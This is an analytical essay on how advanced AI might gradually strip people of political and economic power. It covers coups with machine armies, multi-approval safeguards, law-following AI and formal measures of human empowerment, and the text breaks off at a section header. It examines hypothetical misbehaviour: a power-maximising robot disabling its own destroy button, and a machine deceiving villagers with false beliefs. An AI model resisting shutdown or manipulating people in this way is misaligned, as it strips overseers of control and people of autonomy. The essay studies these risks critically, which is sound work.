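Kulveit and colleagues argue that even when a healthy state corrects a failing economy, the remedy can move the problem somewhere else. If the state taxes AI companies and pays everyone an income, nobody starves, but people depend on a state that no longer needs them. If the state regulates AI-made culture to protect voters from manipulation, it gains more power over what voters think. Companies that profit from replacing workers can also spend the money on lobbying.

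People might stay rich while losing influence. Kulveit and colleagues compare this outcome to the position of many Indigenous peoples in North America, whose art is in some ways livelier than ever but who have little influence over the countries they live in. In a worse outcome, machines outbid people for land and energy until many can't afford necessities.

### Why elites extended the vote

History gives some support to the idea that rulers share power when they have to. Britain extended the vote in 1832, 1867 and 1884, and taxes rose from about 8% of national product in 1867 to nearly 19% in 1927. In *Why Did the West Extend the Franchise?*, Acemoglu and Robinson (2000) argue that the rich elite let poorer people vote, even though they could then vote to tax it, because it feared revolution. A promise to share its wealth would not have been believable, they argue, because the elite could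 have broken it once the danger had passed, while the vote was much harder to take back.

To illustrate their model with invented numbers, suppose a country has eight poor people with incomes of £100 a year and two rich people with £1,100 each.

- If nothing changes, each poor person gets £100.
- If the poor can vote, they set a tax of 30%, the most they can collect before people hide their income, and share the proceeds equally. Each of them then has £160.
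- If they revolt, they destroy 60% of the country's income and divide the rest, which gives them £150 each and leaves the rich with nothing.

A revolt can succeed only in dangerous years, such as those after a lost war. The rich could pay the poor £60 each in those years and nothing in quiet ones. If one year in five is dangerous, the poor can expect to average £112, so they would rather revolt while they can. The rich prevent a revolt by giving them the vote, which still leaves each rich person with £860. But if nine years in ten are dangerous, the payments bring the average to £154, and the rich can keep power by paying almost every year. Acemoglu and Robinson suggest that this may be why Germany, which had the strongest socialist party of the time, introduced a welfare state.

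Now suppose machine police make sure that no revolt can ever succeed. In the model, the rich then neither pay nor extend the vote.

They might also take back votes they had already granted. The model assumes this won't happen because people are hard to exclude once they have formed political parties, but machines could make excluding them easier. Acemoglu and Robinson's *A Theory of Political Transitions* does allow for reversals. Democracy redistributes more, which gives the rich a reason to stage a coup, especially in more unequal countries. Automation would probably make countries more unequal if income shifted from workers to the owners of machines.

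Elites may have extended the vote for reasons besides fear of revolution. Acemoglu and Robinson name three rival explanations: the elite's values changed, competing factions wanted new supporters, or the middle class pushed for reform. They accept that all three probably contributed, especially to votes for women, but think the threat of revolution was the main reason poorer people got the vote in Britain, France, Germany and Sweden. If changing values mattered more than they think, people who believe in democracy might keep it even when nobody could force them to.

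If machines take most jobs while the police and army are still human, the poor will have little to lose by revolting, and the elite will have more reason than ever to make concessions. The elite will have much less reason to do so if machines replace the police and army first. *Position* (2026) argues that legislatures should pass a "token tax" on AI before governments lose their incentive to serve citizens.

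Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, expects people to use their leverage in time. He objects that Kulveit and colleagues consider only feedback that makes things worse, and describe a society sliding towards catastrophe without meaningful opposition. He thinks people will organise and fight over AI because of what they expect it to do, perhaps well before it happens. That is plausible, and the November row over handing decisions to machines may be an early example. But Kulveit and colleagues do consider resistance, and argue that companies will use their growing wealth to weaken it. Organised workers have also lost many disputes over new machinery.

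### The comparison with oil states

Some countries, which political scientists call rentier states, already get much of their revenue from outside sources such as oil exports rather than from their citizens' work. Kulveit told CBS News that governments with oil money are often authoritarian because they can do without most people's taxes and votes. He said states run on AI could become authoritarian for the same reason.

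*Position* makes the same comparison but overstates it by claiming that most citizens of Venezuela, Saudi Arabia and Oman live in abject poverty. That isn't true of Saudi Arabia or Oman, where oil money has long paid for public jobs and services. Their citizens are closer to the milder outcome, living comfortably but with little say in government.

Researchers disagree about whether oil fuels authoritarianism. Stephen Haber and Victor Menaldo argue in *Do Natural Resources Fuel Authoritarianism?* (2011) that earlier studies compared countries that differed in many ways besides oil. As Andersen and Ross explain, Haber and Menaldo used data going back to 1800, allowed for lasting differences between countries, and found no evidence of a resource curse. But Ross writes in *The Politics of the Resource Curse* (2013) that there is robust evidence that oil makes authoritarian governments last longer.

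Oil might keep dictators in power without bringing down established democracies. Norway was a democracy before it found oil and still is one. If AI had the same effect, it would mainly harm people who already lack the vote.

But an oil state still needs people to staff its army, police and offices, and a state run by AI might not. Norway's government also taxes people with ordinary jobs. So oil states are a weak test of the theory, and Norway's success is only modest reassurance.

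### Whether everybody would lose power

*Gradual Disempowerment* suggests that even presidents and billionaires could lose their influence. *thoughts on gradual disempowerment*, a set of rough notes on the paper, argues that this is unlikely. People own the capital, so they receive the income if machines earn no wages. If machines do earn wages, competition between copies might keep them low, and governments could tax away more than half. Most people might still lose their influence, because few own much capital. But the leaders of states and AI companies would have truthful machines to warn them of what was coming, and would be few enough to make a deal.

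The notes include a guess that a future in which everyone loses power, even though the machines are aligned, is about a tenth as likely as extreme concentration of power or a catastrophe caused by misaligned machines. They give no calculation for this.

A person can keep a formal power long after losing the real one. His Majesty's Revenue and Customs collects British taxes in the King's name, but the King doesn't set the rates or decide how to spend the money. A president whose machines draft every law and run every department might end up in a similar position. However, British kings noticed they were losing power, and some fought to keep it. Parliament's supporters beheaded Charles I, and James II fled the country. Today's powerful people would probably fight too, with the help of better advisers.

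Whether machines or a few hundred people hold all the power may not matter much to a bus driver in Leeds, but it affects which protections would work. Requiring human officials may slow a drift towards machine rule, but it won't help if those officials are the ones seizing power.

The notes also suggest leaving much of the problem for later, since a gradual change gives people time to understand it and AI could help them respond. That would be sensible if people's ability to respond stayed the same, but on Acemoglu and Robinson's account, it would shrink as machines replaced workers and soldiers.

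### How people lose a decision

People can't respond to a loss of influence unless they notice it. *A Formal Model of How Artificial Intelligence Erodes Human Agency* (Moon and Boudreaux, 2026) proposes measuring this loss with social choice theory, the mathematics of how groups make decisions. A decisive coalition is a group that can settle a matter if its members agree, and it is minimal if losing any member would end that ability. Moon and Boudreaux would track how decisive coalitions are distributed, how large the minimal ones are, and who belongs to them.

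A committee that decides by majority vote shows what this would pick up.

| Committee | Votes needed | Can people decide alone? | Can machines decide alone? |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 people | 3 | Yes, any three | There are none |
| 3 people, after software replaces two | 2 | Yes, any two | There are none |
| 5 people and 4 AIs | 5 | Only if all five agree | No |
| 5 people and 6 AIs | 6 | No | Yes, if all six agree |

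The second row shows what Moon and Boudreaux call human disenfranchisement, where automation removes people from a decision. The last two rows show AI enfranchisement, where machines join the group that decides. The five people in the last row still have their votes, but they can no longer pass anything even if they all vote together.

In the model's end state, a single minimal coalition is decisive for every choice. That coalition could consist of machines or of one president with an obedient army. The measure would therefore detect both the drift towards machines and the concentration of power that critics of *Gradual Disempowerment* expect.

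Boudreaux told RAND that people might not be able to return from that state, because the machines would have to agree to give power back, people might have lost the skills to use it, and removing machines from so many institutions would be costly and complicated.

The remaining route, agenda control, doesn't require giving a machine a vote. Suppose a town council has money for one project. Its three members rank the options like this:

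| Councillor | First choice | Second choice | Third choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| Asha | Clinic | Library | Tram |
| Boris | Library | Tram | Clinic |
| Chen | Tram | Clinic | Library |

Asha and Chen prefer the clinic to the library, Asha and Boris prefer the library to the tram, and Boris and Chen prefer the tram to the clinic. So whichever project the council picks, two of its three members would prefer the same alternative.

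An AI clerk arranges the votes. The council first chooses between two projects, and the winner then faces the third.

| First vote | Winner | Second vote | Project the town gets |
|---|---|---|---|
| Clinic or library | Clinic | Clinic or tram | Tram |
| Library or tram | Library | Library or clinic | Clinic |
| Clinic or tram | Tram | Tram or library | Library |

The clerk can get any project it wants by saving it for last, although every vote is free and every voter is human.

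Asha might foresee that if the clinic wins the first vote in the top row, the town will get the tram, which she likes least. She could vote for the library instead, and it would go on to beat the tram. But if all three councillors think ahead like this, each order still leads to a different project, so a clerk that expects them to can choose another order.

Preferences don't always form a cycle. If Chen preferred the library to the clinic, the library would beat both other projects whatever the order of the votes. The clerk could then stop the library only by leaving it off the list, in which case the town would get the tram. Boudreaux worries most about this kind of agenda control, because people may never learn what the machine has excluded.

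Counting the councillors would reveal nothing, since any two of them can still decide. Boudreaux would also track how often people override AI recommendations, how long they have to decide, and how many kinds of decisions a machine handles. The councillors could draw the order of votes by lot and let any resident add a project to the list. That would largely solve the problem for three simple projects, but not for a thousand-page budget that only the clerk knows how to write.

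### Votes reserved for people

A law could reserve the vote in elections for people, even if some machines one day had a claim to a share in government. A similar rule could apply to committees. Moon and Boudreaux suggest minimum human participation in high-stakes areas such as democratic government, the military and critical infrastructure. If every decision of the mixed committee needed at least three human votes, the six AIs could no longer act alone.

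This rule is good and easy to check, but it doesn't address agenda control. Kulveit and colleagues expect politicians to ask AI which laws to pass, how to write them and what existing laws mean. They also doubt that more direct democracy would solve the problem, because it might leave the state more exposed to AI-made culture's influence on what voters want.

*AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026) proposes that people collectively control the machines as well as the legislature. It treats a deployed AI system as a social choice function, a rule that turns many people's preferences into one decision, and judges that rule by standards from voting theory, such as the common one that no single person should always get her way. Judging systems this way could make it much clearer whom a machine serves. But no rule can remove the council's cycle, so somebody would still have to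 decide how to settle such cases.

An election result is also only an instruction. If a president loses and orders the army to ignore the result, what happens next depends on whether the army obeys.

### Machines that obey the law

In August 1991, Soviet special forces refused to storm the Russian parliament building during an attempted coup, which soon collapsed. Replacing human soldiers with machines that followed every order would remove the protection that such refusals provide. Under a proposal called law-following AI, engineers would design AI agents to refuse to break the law even when their users told them to. Machine soldiers built this way would refuse to close a parliament illegally, and might do so more reliably than frightened conscripts.

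Machines that obeyed the law would still need to know what the law was. In March 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. The act won the required two-thirds majority, but the authorities had arrested or driven out the Communist deputies, and stormtroopers had packed the building. A machine that checked only the tally would have obeyed Hitler from then on. Letting it declare the act invalid would have given it more power than most judges have.

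Independent human courts could decide such questions for the machines. That seems better than letting each machine interpret the constitution, but anyone planning a coup would try to control the courts first. The judges would also need to understand the law, but Kulveit and colleagues fear that machines may draft laws too complex for people to follow without help.

Law-following AI would do less to prevent gradual disempowerment. A company that replaces its workers with machines usually breaks no law, and neither does a minister who accepts every recommendation from an AI. People would have to pass laws against these things before a law-following machine could refuse to take part.

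### Safeguards against coups

Coups have usually needed many people's help. Suppose a general needs ten officers, and each has an 80% chance of obeying an illegal order. If they decide independently, the chance that all ten obey is about 11%. If the general needs only one technician to redirect a machine army, and the technician is as likely to obey as each officer, the chance is 80%. Real officers watch one another, so their decisions aren't independent, but needing fewer accomplices would still help the general.

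Solving alignment could make it easier to seize power with AI, because someone who wants to do so needs an AI that reliably does what he wants. Hellrigel-Holderbaum and Dung (2025) make this point in *Misalignment or misuse?* and argue that many current alignment techniques plausibly increase the risk of catastrophic misuse, though they think it is possible in principle to design techniques that don't.

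With several safeguards, a coup would again need more accomplices. Major operations by a machine army could require approval from several people who answer to different institutions. If five people each had an 80% chance of approving an illegal order, and decided independently, the chance that all five approved would be 33%. Governments could buy military AI from more than one company, and outside inspectors could search it for hidden loyalties to whoever built it. The companies would need similar checks on their own executives, who could otherwise tamper with a system before selling it.

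These measures are worth having even if superintelligence never arrives. Their main weakness is that they would often restrain the people best placed to introduce them. An army may also have good reasons to want fewer approvals, since an enemy's missiles could land before five people have signed.

### Rivals that check one another

Rival AI systems could watch one another and report an attempted coup. They might also agree to divide power among themselves, as Russia, Prussia and Austria agreed to divide Poland in the eighteenth century.

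Another drawback of rivalry is that it drives companies and states to replace people. Two competing armies may stop each other from conquering the world while both remove human officers to react faster. Kulveit and colleagues accept that limits on AI will therefore serve mostly as stopgaps. The more wealth or power people give up by obeying a limit, the more reason they have to get around it, and a country that keeps people in charge may fall behind one that doesn't.

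*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* is more hopeful about agreements. Only a few states and companies lead in AI, they deal with each other repeatedly, and they could punish anyone who cheated. That might be enough to limit the number of machines in command posts. But it would be easier for a country to hide a change in how much its generals defer to machines than to hide a tank factory.

### Owning the machines

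People who don't work can live well if they own assets. If everyone owned a share of the machine economy, they might keep their income and some influence even if no one needed their labour. But people who run their own investments may fall behind the machines even if they start with far more wealth.

Suppose people run 90% of the world's wealth and machines run 10%. Human-run wealth grows by 18% a year and machine-run wealth by 20%. Human-run wealth starts at nine times machine-run wealth, and each year that ratio is multiplied by 1.18/1.20, or about 0.983.

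| Years | Ratio of human-run to machine-run wealth | Human-run share |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.0 | 90% |
| 50 | 3.9 | 80% |
| 100 | 1.7 | 63% |
| 131 | 1.0 | 50% |
| 200 | 0.3 | 24% |

In the first fifty years, human-run wealth grows nearly 4,000-fold, so hardly anyone would feel that something had gone wrong. The gap needn't come from bad decisions. It would be the same if both groups earned 20% a year but people spent 2% of their wealth each year on living expenses. People would notice the gap mainly when they bid against machines for things in fixed supply, such as land.

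*thoughts on gradual disempowerment* would object that machine-run wealth need not belong to machines. Someone who let an AI invest all her money without supervision could earn the full 20% and keep her share. Like the heiress who never opens her company's letters, she would still own the wealth, as long as the machine remained loyal and she could take it back. The table shows a loss to humanity only if no human owns or benefits from the machine-run wealth, and a law against machines owning property could help prevent that.

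Taxes could also close the gap. A 10% tax on income from machine-run wealth would reduce that wealth's growth from 20% to 18% and hold the human-run share at 90%, even if the government wasted the money. If a government is willing and able to collect the tax, the gap is easy to close, even though it looks unstoppable over two centuries.

People who own a lot at the start may still lose power when the economy changes quickly. Kulveit and colleagues cite Beren Millidge's example of the English landed aristocracy, who began the industrial revolution in a strong position but lost power to entrepreneurs. They owned the land, but much of the new wealth came from factories. Similarly, ordinary savers couldn't easily buy shares in OpenAI or Anthropic during the years when those companies first grew large.

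Ownership would also have to become much broader and stay that way. In 1992, Russia began giving its citizens vouchers that they could exchange for shares in state companies. Many people sold theirs cheaply because they needed cash, and a few businessmen soon controlled much of the country's industry. A government could forbid people to sell their shares in the machine economy, but it would probably have to manage those shares for them. Alaska has paid its residents a yearly dividend from an investment fund built on oil revenue since 1982. In 2016 the governor cut the dividend by about half, and the state's highest court upheld the cut.

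If nobody needs their labour, people who live entirely on dividends can't earn back what they lose. They therefore have more to fear from a single theft or a change in the law than a worker, who can rebuild her savings from her wages.

### What would enforce the protections

Property rights depend on courts, and courts depend on police to enforce their judgements. The police are supposed to obey laws made by representatives whom voters can dismiss. If the police ignore the voters, people can still stop work, refuse to pay taxes or fill the streets until enough officers change sides. Once machines do the work and the policing, those responses would be much less effective. People's rights would then depend on whether the machines were designed to protect those rights or whoever controlled the machines chose to respect them.

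Keeping some police and soldiers human would help only if they could stop the machines. Ten thousand ceremonial guards wouldn't protect anyone from an automated army. People who physically controlled the power stations might, as long as the machines needed the electricity and couldn't take the stations by force.

Moon and Boudreaux recommend that organisations regularly assess whether they could restore human decision-making, which would mean keeping people who know how to do the work. A city could run its courts without AI for a week each year. If the courts couldn't manage, the city would learn this while it still had time to train more people.

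Engineers could also build police and military machines that stop working unless an elected assembly renews their authority every year. Rulers would then need the assembly's cooperation to keep their power, whereas a law against abusing the machines would need someone to enforce it. Parliament once used a similar check on the British army. After James II fled, it declared it illegal to keep an army in peacetime without its consent. For most of the next two centuries, it authorised army discipline for only about a year at a time, so a king who stopped calling Parliament would have lost the legal basis for disciplining his soldiers.

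The machines would have to be unable to forge the renewal or build successors that didn't need it, which is as hard to verify as the limits on Birch's machine. The assembly would also have to be willing to let the authority lapse, and it might not be if a neighboring country had machines that needed no renewal.

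## Machines designed to leave people room to act

Laws and assemblies restrain machines from outside, but engineers might also design a machine to leave some decisions to people, even decisions it would make better. Yudkowsky's *Free to Optimize* (January 2009) suggests how such a machine could help people without running their lives.

### Better rules instead of favours

Yudkowsky starts with judges, who follow earlier decisions even when they could now make better ones, because people can sign contracts and make plans only if they know how courts will rule. On this view, the law exists to give people a predictable setting in which to improve their own futures, not to make the world perfect. A superintelligence could do the same on a larger scale by improving the background rules of the world, keeping them stable and easy to understand, and otherwise leaving people "free of meddling gods".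 People could then treat those rules as they treat gravity. They don't pray to it to spare their aeroplanes, because they know it works the same way every time, so they learn how it works and use it.

He has two worries about a machine that simply helps whoever needs it. Its help might be so reliable that people stop trying, as some children with large trust funds do. It might also be so strong that the result no longer depends on what they do. To illustrate this, he imagines a machine designed to make sure someone has at least $1,000,000. It predicts that she will earn $999,750, so it gives her $250. The gift is small, but if she had done nothing, the machine would have given her the whole million. A second machine gives her a million whatever she does.

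| What she earns | What she ends up with if the machine tops her up | What she ends up with if the machine always gives her a million |
|---|---|---|
| $0 | $1,000,000 | $1,000,000 |
| $500,000 | $1,000,000 | $1,500,000 |
| $999,750 | $1,000,000 | $1,999,750 |

The second machine gives her far more, yet every dollar she earns still makes a difference. So the size of a gift doesn't reliably show how much control it takes away. We also need to know what the machine would have done if she had acted differently, as we did with Frankfurt's Black.

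The machine could pretend that it wouldn't help, so that people would keep trying. Yudkowsky rejects this because people may want to steer their own lives, not just believe that they do.

One reader doubted that good rules could be simple. "Nobody goes hungry" is easy to say, but applying it means judging who is hungry and what would help, so people might end up living under an alien mind after all. Yudkowsky answered that judges' reasoning is also complicated, but people can predict it because they can reason the same way. He conceded that this would work less well with minds cleverer than ours.

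### A death the machine could prevent

Suppose a boy falls through the ice on a pond, and a superintelligence could lift him out in a second. If it does nothing because it thinks people should run their own lives, it is like a man who stands and watches a child drown.

Yudkowsky doesn't discuss such a case, but he says that if he were trying to cure cancer, he wouldn't care whether he or the machine cured it. So he doesn't think every good result has to be people's own work. His proposal would also let the machine save Emil, as long as it did so by a general rule. If ice never broke under a child, parents would know this and could plan around it as they plan around gravity. But the proposal wouldn't let the machine save Emil in answer to his mother's prayer and then let the next child drown.

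A death that no rule covers is a harder case. Suppose a man is about to eat a new kind of nut, and only the machine knows that he is fatally allergic to it. Knocking the bowl out of his hand would be meddling, but if the machine waits and changes the rules afterwards, he will already be dead. Predictability is a weak reason to let him die, since one rescue would hardly make anyone's life harder to plan. And if the machine would do the same for anybody, it is following a rule that nobody dies by accident unless they have chosen to run the risk.

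But the same reasoning could justify preventing bankruptcies and unhappy marriages. Each rule would look kind, but together they would leave people like the woman who gets a million dollars whether she works or not. The machine could instead prevent only harms that destroy a person's ability to act. Someone who goes bankrupt can start again, and may have learned something about borrowing, but if Emil drowns, he can no longer act or learn. So even someone who cared only about agency would want the machine to prevent most deaths, while letting people make mistakes they can recover from. The line is blurry, because addiction can also take away much of a person's ability to act.

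### Measuring room to act

Engineers would need to tell the machine what counts as room to act. The best-known measure is empowerment, which Alexander Klyubin, Daniel Polani and Chrystopher Nehaniv proposed in 2005. As Ellis, Myers and colleagues (2025), in *Training LLM Agents to Empower Humans*, explain, it is the largest possible mutual information between an agent's actions and the state that results:

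E = max I(A; S′)

Here A is the agent's action, or a series of actions, and S′ is the resulting state. Mutual information, I, is how much knowing the action tells an observer about the result:

I(A; S′) = H(S′) − H(S′ | A)

H measures uncertainty in bits. The first term is the observer's uncertainty about the result before he knows the action, and the second is the uncertainty that remains once he knows it. "Max" means that we imagine the agent choosing her actions in the proportions that make I largest, because the measure concerns what she could do rather than what she usually does.

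Suppose Priya is in a hall and can walk into any of three rooms. If she chooses each a third of the time, the observer starts with log₂ 3, or about 1.58 bits, of uncertainty about where she will end up. Knowing which door she took removes all of it, so her empowerment is 1.58 bits. Unlocking a fourth room raises it to log₂ 4, or 2 bits. If a robot carries her back to the hall whichever room she enters, her empowerment falls to 0, because, as *Efficient Empowerment* (2015) explains, an agent has no control when every action leads to the same next state. Unreliable control gives a value in between. If there are two rooms and a robot guide takes her to the wrong one on one trip in ten, she has 0.53 bits instead of 1.

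Empowerment includes actions that people could take but never do. Priya can choose among four rooms, so she has 2 bits of empowerment even if she has never left the hall. Likewise, voters with Black's devices in their brains would have no empowerment over who won, even if the devices had never interfered. The measure could therefore detect an unused power to interfere, if whoever calculated it knew what the devices would do.

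But empowerment doesn't measure whether anyone cares about the results. If Priya is locked in a cell with ten switches that each turn a lamp on or off, she can produce 2<sup>10</sup>, or 1,024, patterns of light. Her empowerment is then 10 bits, five times the 2 bits she had with four rooms to walk into.

*Goal Revelation as a Bridge Between Information-Theoretic Empowerment and Capability-Based Human Power* (Ruiz-Serra, Gavenčiak and Heitzig, 2026) proves that a machine maximising empowerment could make this mistake. In the paper's example, a person has four possible goals and three steps to act. A robot can either let her reach her goals or let her play with seven useless switches.

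- With the switches, she can flip one of the seven or do nothing at each step. That makes 8 × 8 × 8 = 512 possible histories, or 9 bits.
- With real help, she can reach any of the four goals at any of the three steps, or reach none. That makes 13 possible histories, or about 3.7 bits.

The robot therefore gives her the switches, and she can't reach any of her goals. Claude drafted the paper and did its derivations under one author's direction, but anyone can check these two counts by hand.

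Empowerment also doesn't depend on which action leads to which result. If every button in a lift goes to the wrong floor, an observer who knows the wiring can still predict the floor from the button, so the lift gives its passengers as much empowerment as one that works. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues show that a related measure, how much a result reveals about what the person was trying to do, has the same fault. They compare an interface that gives people what they want 90% of the time with one that swaps the two goals, so that people never get what they want. Both interfaces score 0.9 bits. Passengers could soon learn which button to press, but in an economy people might never find out which actions lead to the results they want.

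### Counting goals instead

Heitzig and Potham (2025), in *Model-Based Soft Maximization of Suitable Metrics of Long-Term Human Power*, try to avoid these problems by measuring whether people can reach goals. Their machine would work roughly like this:

1. It lists goals a person might have. Each goal is a set of situations, such as all those in which she is in the garden. It doesn't try to guess which goal she actually has.
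2. For each goal, it estimates the probability, V, that she would reach it if she tried, given how the machine and everyone else would behave.
3. It squares these probabilities, adds them up and takes the logarithm, so her power is log₂ ΣV².
4. It combines everyone's power into one score, in which losses count most for people who have little.
5. It adds up these scores over the future, counting later ones slightly less, and favours actions that raise the total.

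It favours the best action without always choosing it, because the measure may have left out something important.

Squaring the probabilities gives a higher score when results are reliable. If Priya can choose between two certain results, the total is 1² + 1² = 2, which is 1 bit. If she can only choose between two coin tosses, each with its own two possible results, she has a 50% chance of getting whichever of the four results she wants, so the total is 4 × (½)² = 1, which is 0 bits.

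The light switches are worth nothing if no goal on the list mentions them, but the cell is worth 10 bits again if the list includes a separate goal for every pattern of lamps. Heitzig and Potham hope to draw up the list from what language models have learned about people's goals in general. Somebody would still have to decide that, say, praying at a particular shrine matters and patterns of lamps don't. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues, who include Heitzig, warn that a machine could game the choice of goals.

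The machine also allows for people's limited rationality. It assumes that they act partly from habit and partly from imperfect calculation, which makes them more likely, but not certain, to choose better options. It also assumes that they prepare for the worst thing the machine hasn't committed itself not to do. This worst-case assumption isn't meant to be realistic, but it gives the machine a reason to make commitments that help people plan, such as labelling its buttons.

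One consequence is that offering more options can reduce someone's power. Suppose Priya wants one dish on a menu and is about seven times as likely to choose it as any particular other dish. Ignoring delays, the two measures give these results:

| Dishes on the menu | Chance that she gets the one she wants | Empowerment, in bits | Heitzig and Potham's measure, in bits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2 | 88% | 1.0 | 0.6 |
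| 6 | 60% | 2.6 | 1.1 |
| 50 | 13% | 5.6 | −0.2 |

A machine that maximised empowerment would keep adding dishes, while theirs would stop at about six.

In *A Fair Objective for Human-Empowerment-Preserving AI* (August 2026), Heitzig and Potham give the approach a firmer basis. They list conditions that a fair measure should meet and prove that only a few formulas meet them all. For example, the measure must not depend on which person is which, and moving some power from a stronger person to a weaker one must raise the total. The proofs don't show that anyone should accept the conditions, and Heitzig and Potham acknowledge that some may seem extreme.

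The new paper also calculates when the machine should ask people to confirm an order. Suppose someone gives the wrong order one time in ten, and each extra step reduces the value of getting what she wants by 1%. If the machine obeys at once, she gets on average 0.89 of the value she would get with no mistakes or delay. If it asks her to confirm once, she gets 0.96. Asking her twice would lower this slightly because of the added delay.

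### Helping one person at another's expense

A robot built to serve only its owner, Priya, may clear crates out of her way by pushing them into her neighbour Karl's path, because its goal doesn't include keeping his path clear. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues cite a preprint in which an assistant that maximised one person's empowerment reduced a bystander's empowerment in 27% to 56% of randomly generated environments.

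Heitzig and Potham's formula for combining people's power is meant to stop a machine from taking away one person's last real choice to benefit another. In the simplest version, the machine gives each person a penalty of 1 divided by the number of goals she can effectively reach, and tries to keep the total penalty low. If Karl can reach two goals and the machine takes one away, his penalty rises from ½ to 1. If Priya can already reach two goals, giving her more lowers her penalty by less than ½, however many she gains. The trade would raise the total, so the machine won't make it.

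However, the machine would take Karl's choice if doing so let it raise both Priya and her sister from two options to five. Their penalties would fall by 0.3 each, or 0.6 in total, while Karl's would rise by only 0.5. Designers can strengthen the protection by raising the number of options to a power, ξ, before dividing. The 2026 paper proves that this protects one person's last choice against 2<sup>ξ</sup> − 1 others who have two options each.

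To protect Karl against a million people, ξ would have to be about 20. But the machine would then give almost no weight to anyone except the person with the least power. It would choose to give someone with one option a 45% chance of reaching a second over giving unlimited options to a million people who had two each. No value of ξ seems to match what most people would think fair, because most would want to protect Karl's basic choices without giving him priority in everything else.

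### What the experiments showed

The 2025 paper tests its measure in a small simulated grid, where a locked door separates a person from the square she wants to reach. The robot isn't told which square that is, so it counts every open square as a possible goal. In all five training runs, it learned to fetch the key, unlock the door and move out of her way.

This shows that a robot using the method can help somebody without guessing what they want. But a robot that maximised ordinary empowerment would probably have opened the door too, so the experiment doesn't show that the new measure is better. The grid also contained only one person, so the experiment didn't test how the machine would treat Karl.

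The 2026 paper is purely theoretical and leaves further experiments to a companion paper. Nobody has yet shown how the approach works in large environments with real people, and Heitzig and Potham want independent researchers to try to make it fail. They also worry that a machine might learn a convenient but false picture of the world. If it overestimated what people could do, it would give itself a good score without helping anybody.

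Ellis and colleagues have tested a simpler idea on real people. They trained language models to complete only the predictable parts of people's code and leave the important choices to the programmers. To do this, they cut existing programs at random points and used a language model to estimate how predictable the next stretch of each one was. They trained the assisting model to write the longest stretch that stayed above a set level of probability, and to stop there.

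In tests with a simulated programmer, this method raised the success rate by an average of 192% compared with an assistant trained on fixed lengths of the same code. In a study of 18 people, 78% preferred the new assistant to an untrained one that made suggestions of limited length. The new assistant made fewer suggestions, about 208 per person instead of 333, and people accepted 8.1% of them instead of 6.2%. They also deleted less of what they accepted. All the tests used competitive programming problems, which have clear right answers, and the method estimates empowerment only roughly.

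Ellis and colleagues suggest that future assistants could automatically take any action that a person would predictably take. People may well like an assistant that stops at the right point, but a predictable choice can still be important. If a woman has voted for the same party for forty years, such an assistant might fill in her ballot, which would leave her less room to reconsider just because she had never done so before.

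It may be safer to use measures of human power to check machines than to train them. Ruiz-Serra and colleagues point out that a system rewarded for its own measurements has a reason to corrupt them. They suggest that monitors use records of how people use a system to compare how often people achieve their aims with how often they would do so by chance. If the first rate fell towards the second, people's aims would be making less difference to what happened. But the monitors would need to know those aims, and they could miss a machine that kept the success rate high by steering people towards easy goals.

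### Whose power it is

If a machine gave people more options than they had ever had and kept those options open, it would be a weak objection that the options came from the machine. It would be a stronger objection that the machine decided when people could use them. A boat that a father gives his daughter is hers, but if he keeps the only key and lets her sail when he thinks it will do her good, she is only borrowing it.

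Heitzig and Potham analyse a robot that maximises human power and can disable its own pause and destroy buttons. In most cases, it disables the destroy button, because pressing it would permanently deprive people of the robot's help. It usually leaves the pause button working, unless it predicts that people would use it too often or estimates that they need its help too much. A machine designed to maximise human power could therefore prevent people from getting rid of it. By Pettit's standard, it would then dominate them however many options it gave them.

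Heitzig and Potham aren't sure this is a fault, since the machine would do it only when doing so increased human power by their measure. But the measure treats being able to destroy the machine as one goal among many. People's other options depend on what the machine does, so if they can't stop it, they can lose all those options too.

The machine might also give people false beliefs about one another if this helped them reach their goals. For example, it could tell every villager that all the others had already promised to help repair a dam. The villagers would repair it and have more options than before, but the machine would have manipulated them into doing so. A measure of people's power can therefore rise while they lose autonomy.

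Engineers could require the machine to leave the destroy button working, even if that lowered its score. People might still be afraid to press it if they had forgotten how to live without the machine. Heitzig and Potham suggest making the machine assume a small chance that it will one day start acting at random, or even against people. It would then have a reason to teach people to manage without it.

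Yudkowsky's stable rules may come closer to giving people power of their own. People wouldn't control the rules, but they could choose their own course under them, as sailors do with the wind, and the rules wouldn't change to steer them toward an outcome somebody else prefers. Someone would still have to choose the rules. If a machine chose them, even through something like coherent extrapolated volition, people would live under a constitution they might have no power to amend, unlike most citizens today.

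They would have that power if they could change the rules by a slow procedure that the machine could not block. They might use it badly, for example if a majority decided that life had become too safe and voted to let the ice break again. If the machine overruled them, it would still control the rules, but if it followed the vote, a child like Emil might drown because of how his neighbours voted, as a child might today because a council decided not to fence a pond.

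## Declining to build superintelligence

The proposals discussed so far assume that a superintelligence exists and try to keep some power for people. It might be simpler not to build one. Then there would be no superintelligence to replace people, and nobody would have to verify its aims or write a constitution for it. Sparrow comes close to this conclusion because he thinks even a friendly machine would be a master. Mowshowitz of thezvi thinks every other plan he knows of either leads to a handover or is at least as bad as one. But the plan works only if almost everyone who could build a superintelligence declines to.

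### Never, not yet, or only in part

A society could refuse superintelligence forever, wait until certain conditions hold, or allow only AI that lacks some of the properties that would let it replace people.

Yudkowsky and Nate Soares, the best-known opponents of superintelligence, expect it to kill everybody and propose a worldwide ban with no end date. Yet Bostrom (2026), in *Optimal Timing for Superintelligence*, notes that even they seem to favour building it eventually. Later generations could repeal a ban but might be unable to get rid of a superintelligence. That is a good reason to wait when in doubt, though it doesn't help people who would die during the wait.

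Aguirre proposes a limit based on three properties: autonomy, generality and intelligence. He would prevent companies from building systems that combine all three at or above the level of the most capable people, and encourage "Tool AI" that lacks at least one. A self-driving car, for example, is autonomous but narrow. A personal assistant can be autonomous and general if it isn't very capable, and a highly intelligent general system can be safe enough if it only answers questions. He would let humanity as a whole decide later whether to go further.

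Aguirre would enforce this partly through liability. The makers of a system with all three properties would have to pay for any harm it did, even if they had been careful, and some executives could face criminal charges. This should discourage reckless companies, but it wouldn't do much to prevent a handover. If such a system ran a county well for ten years, the residents might have lost all control over how it was run, but nobody would have an injury to sue for.

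Autonomy is also easy to add to a passive system. A short program can repeatedly prompt the system for the next action and carry it out. Aguirre therefore wants hard caps on computing power as well.

### What a halt would require

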